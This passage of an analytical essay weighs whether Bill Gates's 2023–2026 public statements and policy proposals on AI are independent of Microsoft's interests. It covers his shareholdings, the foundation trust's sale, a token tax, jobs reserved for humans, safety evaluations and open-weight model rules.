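Gates may have had a slower influence through the argument he lost in 2019. In the April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The comparison comes from Gates's own career. IBM bought the operating system for its first personal computer from his young company, which went on to sell the same software to IBM's competitors and outgrew IBM. Nadella told the court that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and that he had therefore wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge and capabilities. This is close to what Gates had urged three years earlier. But every senior person at Microsoft knows the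 IBM story, and a chief executive about to commit $10 billion to a single supplier could have had the same worry without Gates's help.

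## Are Gates's public views on AI independent of Microsoft's interests?

Gates's independence depends partly on what he owns, because an adviser who holds shares in a company gains when they rise, even if the company rejects his advice. The public knows much more about his foundation's investments than about his own.

### The trust's shares and his own

The Gates Foundation Trust, which holds and invests the Gates Foundation's endowment, had about 28.5 million Microsoft shares in early 2025 and none by the end of March 2026. Such figures come from Form 13F, a quarterly filing in which large US investment managers list certain holdings. D/REZZED's *Bill Gates dumped the last of his Foundation's Microsoft stock. But why?* dates press reports of the final sale to May 2026, which fits the filing deadline of 45 days after a quarter ends.

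Some headlines went further and said that Gates had sold all his Microsoft shares. The trust's filings can't show that, because they list only the trust's investments, not his personal holdings. The last official count of his own shares is in Microsoft's 2019 proxy statement, which was sent to shareholders before the annual meeting and listed what each director owned. He had about 103 million shares, a little over 1% of the company and more than three times what the trust held in early 2025. He left the board before the next proxy statement came out. His current stake is unknown, because an individual shareholder generally has to disclose a stake only when it passes 5%, so he could have sold, kept or given away those shares without announcing it.

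In *In Defence of Bill Gates* (2026), Substack writer Stephen B. Klein argues that Gates is "not someone positioning himself for gain." He treats the trust's sale as a sign of good faith, and notes that Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 and pledged in 2025 to give away virtually all his remaining wealth. The foundation will close on December 31, 2045.

The pledge is a good answer to the charge of greed, but the sale strengthens that answer less than Klein suggests. The trust's money belongs to a charity, so Gates could not have kept its gains anyway. An endowment that has to spend all its money must also sell its investments eventually, whatever Gates thinks of Microsoft. And giving money away does not remove the interest in having more of it. If Gates still owns Microsoft shares and means to leave them to the foundation, a higher share price will pay for more vaccines, and he may care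 about that at least as much as other rich men care about their own comfort.

The foundation also has a tie to OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake. In *A big announcement on AI in Africa*, Gates describes a partnership between the foundation, OpenAI and the government of Rwanda to help health clinics use AI to improve care. This gives the foundation a practical reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if nobody at the foundation profits from the work.

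### What he has told his readers

In his March 2023 essay, Gates described his meetings with OpenAI and gave philanthropic reasons for much of his excitement about AI. He expected it to help with "issues that the Gates Foundation works on", and gave climate change and mathematics teaching as examples. Microsoft announced its Copilot for Word and Excel the same month. Gates's philanthropic reasons may be sincere, but he could also have commercial ones. Cheap AI tutoring would serve the foundation's aims and benefit any company that sells the computing behind it.

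In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026), Gates acknowledged financial ties to the AI industry and his work with Microsoft. He said that any profits would go to his foundation, and left readers to judge whether the ties affected his opinions. AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* quotes his main assurance, that his views "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself".

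That assurance covers only personal profit, and Gates could favour Microsoft for other reasons. He co-founded the company, supported its current chief executive's appointment and has said that he wants it to be in the lead. To judge his independence properly, a reader would need to know roughly how many shares he has, whether Microsoft pays him, and which of its decisions he advises on.

The New York Times interviewed Gates for an hour for its coverage of the essay. Its article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), notes in brackets that he left Microsoft's board in 2020 but does not mention that he went on advising Satya Nadella. Readers could easily have concluded that he had no role at Microsoft after 2020. The article also describes him as "no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company". That is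 true, but owning shares in a company also creates a financial incentive.

Disclosure matters even more in Gates's letter of December 4, 2026, *My open letter to Congress about AI*, because its readers can turn his advice into law. He opens with the urgency of the problem rather than his own interests. He calls the comparison of AI with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

### How his views changed

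In spring 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Gates disagreed. According to Good Morning America, he told ABC News that year that pausing only "the good guys" would probably be self-defeating, because "you definitely want the good guys to have strong AI". In July he published an essay describing the risks of AI as real but manageable. Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity and thought both the best and the worst forecasts were overdramatic.

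By August 2026 he was far more worried. He told Axios in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) that unless something changed, there was "a very high chance" that AI would do more harm than good. His essay warned of permanent job losses, of criminals and governments gaining new power to do harm, and of children who might prefer AI companions to friends. He also told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was a problem for "many years from now", but was no longer sure.

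Gates gave two reasons for speaking out. One was that AI had improved much faster than he expected. He told The New York Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had stunned him in 2026 as only the graphical user interface and OpenAI's demonstration at his house had before. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he now thought the tool was in a meaningful sense better at it than he was. The other was that people in the industry had long said they would stop and think when AI reached certain points, such as making it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he told GeekWire.

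The essay made three proposals:

- Governments should build new institutions, including an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties on the ozone layer.
- Societies should set some work aside for people, which Gates calls "Human Reserved".
- Governments should tax robots and AI tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens that their models process.

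The December letter turned these concerns into a seven-point programme for the new Congress's first hundred days. Its requests include tax laws that favour employing people over automation, and preparations for job losses on the scale of the Great Depression (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now*). AI companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. They could not release sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove safeguards, and federal regulators would have the power to enforce this. At an Axios conference just before the letter came out, Gates said he expected serious cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years.

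Gates is still enthusiastic about some uses of AI, especially in health care, education and farming in poor countries, and the letter asks Congress to speed up its use in government services. So he has not turned against Microsoft's products, but he now wants governments to control how fast and how widely companies deploy them.

### How his views compare with Microsoft's interests

The middle column of this table is an estimate of what would help or hurt Microsoft commercially. The company's own policy on each point may differ.

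| Gates's position | Likely effect on Microsoft | Fit with its interests |
|---|---|---|
| No pause in AI development (2023) | Lets it go on adding OpenAI's models to its products | Agrees |
| Risks are real but manageable (2023) | Reassures customers and regulators | Agrees |
| Taxes that favour employment, including a token tax (2026) | Raises the price of what Azure and Copilot sell | Conflicts |
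| Some jobs reserved for people (2026) | Shrinks the market for AI at work | Conflicts |
| Safety evaluations before release (2026) | Adds cost and delay, which large companies can bear best | Mixed |
| Support for a credible global slowdown (2026) | Slows its fastest-growing business | Conflicts, but he expects no such plan |
| No powerful models whose safeguards users can remove (2026) | Restricts free competitors and favours hosted models | Mostly agrees |

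Gates's 2023 statements in the table are weak evidence of bias, even though they appear to match Microsoft's interests and his statements by 2026 no longer do. Whether a statement reveals a motive depends on how often people without that motive would say the same thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people who wanted to protect Microsoft's profits would have rejected a pause in 2023, as would 70% of disinterested people who were as impressed by GPT-4 as Gates was. His answer would then raise the odds that he was protecting Microsoft by a factor of only about 1.3. Many people with no stake in Microsoft opposed the pause, often for the reason he gave.

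Gates's views can be better evidence of his independence when they conflict with Microsoft's interests. Suppose that only one in twenty people protecting Microsoft would propose a tax on using AI, compared with one in five disinterested people. If Gates proposes one, the odds that he is independent become four times higher. This inference holds only if the tax would hurt Microsoft and has some chance of becoming law. It fails if Gates benefits in some other way, such as through trouble for a competitor or a better reputation.

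The taxes are the best evidence for Gates's independence. Microsoft earns a growing share of its revenue from renting out the computing on which AI models run, and a token tax would fall directly on that business. According to GeekWire, Gates first proposed a tax on robots nine years earlier, around 2017, when he was still a Microsoft director. That makes it hard to argue that he came to the idea only after the trust had sold its shares. Robots were not an important business for Microsoft in 2017, though, so a robot tax would have cost the company little compared with a token tax.

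How much the tax would cost Microsoft depends on details that Gates has not settled. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the August essay, he wants the tax to spare "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as making medicine and education cheaper. His foundation works in both fields and Microsoft sells to both, so a generous exemption would suit the foundation and the company.

Reserving jobs for people would also hurt Microsoft if governments took it far enough. Gates told GeekWire that he had been discussing with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how to raise the share of work reserved for humans to 40%, with shorter working days and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work. No company that sells AI assistants to offices would want to lose that much of its market. But Gates admits that he doesn't know who would choose the jobs or how to stop companies from cheating, and a proposal at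 this stage doesn't threaten anyone's sales.

Gates's support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of his independence than it looks. He wrote in August that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he did not expect this to happen, so he risked little by saying so. By his account, most people in the industry privately say much the same, that they might slow down if everybody else did. His emphasis has also changed more than his principle since 2023. He objected then to a pause that bound only "the good guys", whereas a global slowdown would bind everyone.

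Gates wants more from safety evaluations than the industry has accepted so far. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to let the government test their strongest models up to 30 days before release, but it bars officials from turning this into a licensing requirement. Gates told GeekWire that the arrangement "seems so empty to me", because it set no threshold and no consequence for crossing one. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" he told The New York Times.

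Still, people inside the AI industry now support compulsory evaluation too. Fried reports that Gates's letter endorses recent proposals for restrictions and safety standards from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It is hard to count his agreement with the leaders of Microsoft's most important AI partner as a stand against Microsoft's interests. Large companies can also afford evaluations that might put a small one out of business, so a rule that costs Microsoft money could still leave it better placed against new competitors.

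His position on open-weight models should make a sceptic most suspicious. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Gates wants compulsory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, whether free or commercial, and rules that stop a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. In practice, a powerful model would have to stay on a platform where somebody can monitor its use. Microsoft owns two obvious candidates, its Azure cloud and GitHub, where programmers share code. The rules would also weaken free alternatives to the models Microsoft sells.

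Even so, the safety argument is serious. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Gates was warning about pandemics long before anyone feared that a chatbot might help start one. He would have good reason to hold this view even if he had never worked at Microsoft. Concern about safety and a wish to protect Microsoft's interests would both lead to the same opinion, so it is almost no evidence of his motives. Legislators should judge the rule on its merits and ask who would own the monitored platforms.

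Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence*, a critique of the August essay, warns that the governments and corporations that control AI's infrastructure could capture a new global institution and use it to protect their position. It also observes that many of Gates's worries come from a vision of computing that he promoted through Microsoft and the company still promotes. But it does not accuse him of acting for Microsoft. Its main complaint is that he treats it as certain that AI will soon become cheap and reliable enough to replace most workers, though that is only one possible future.

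### What he says about companies, and his reputation

Gates is more guarded about companies than about policies. He told The New York Times that people in the industry were playing down the dangers to protect "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise", but he avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name. The newspaper, not Gates, pointed out that Microsoft is among those racing to sell businesses AI that could replace their workers. An independent critic would probably have commented on that. His silence could come from loyalty or from a duty of confidence to a company he advises, and it limits how much the public can learn about Microsoft from his general criticism.

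He does not promote Microsoft's products either, at least in these interviews. The tool that shocked him in 2026 was Anthropic's, although Microsoft has sold GitHub Copilot for years. When he described his late-night research to GeekWire, the chatbots he mentioned were Claude and ChatGPT. He also defended Amodei, whose warnings have put him at odds with the White House and much of the industry, as "the person who's the most open about the downsides". These are small things, and Microsoft now offers Anthropic's models too, but if Gates mainly wanted to advertise for Microsoft, he would have mentioned Copilot.

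Gates may also want to restore his reputation, a motive unrelated to Microsoft. The release of Jeffrey Epstein's emails in early 2026 renewed attention to Gates's dealings with the sex offender. Gates pulled out of an AI conference in February, answered questions from a House committee for about six hours in June, and published the essay in August. Nobody has accused him of a crime, and he has called his conduct a mistake. Campaigning for workers and children could help his reputation, so he may benefit even from a proposal that costs Microsoft money. This slightly weakens the evidence from his 2026 views, but the objection does not apply to his earlier support for a robot tax.

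Gates conceded to The New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger because of his vast wealth and his record as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. A federal court found in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who reviewed the August essay for GeekWire, shares the concern about Gates's wealth. He writes that the carers Gates praises for looking after his father were there "because someone could pay them to be there". Home care workers in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and employers already struggle to find enough of them. Reserving the work for humans would therefore limit care to families who can outbid others for it.

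Etzioni supports the robot tax but rejects the token tax, which he compares to taxing keystrokes. A class that learns calculus from an AI tutor uses tokens all day, while a model that replaces a call centre of forty people may use relatively few. People can also run models on their own laptops or on servers abroad, where American tax collectors can't reach them. In practice, he argues, the tax would fall on whoever uses an American company's models over the internet, and would make Chinese models cheaper by comparison. This may well be a good objection to the policy, but if it is right, Gates has proposed a tax that would fall on Microsoft and spare some of its foreign competitors.
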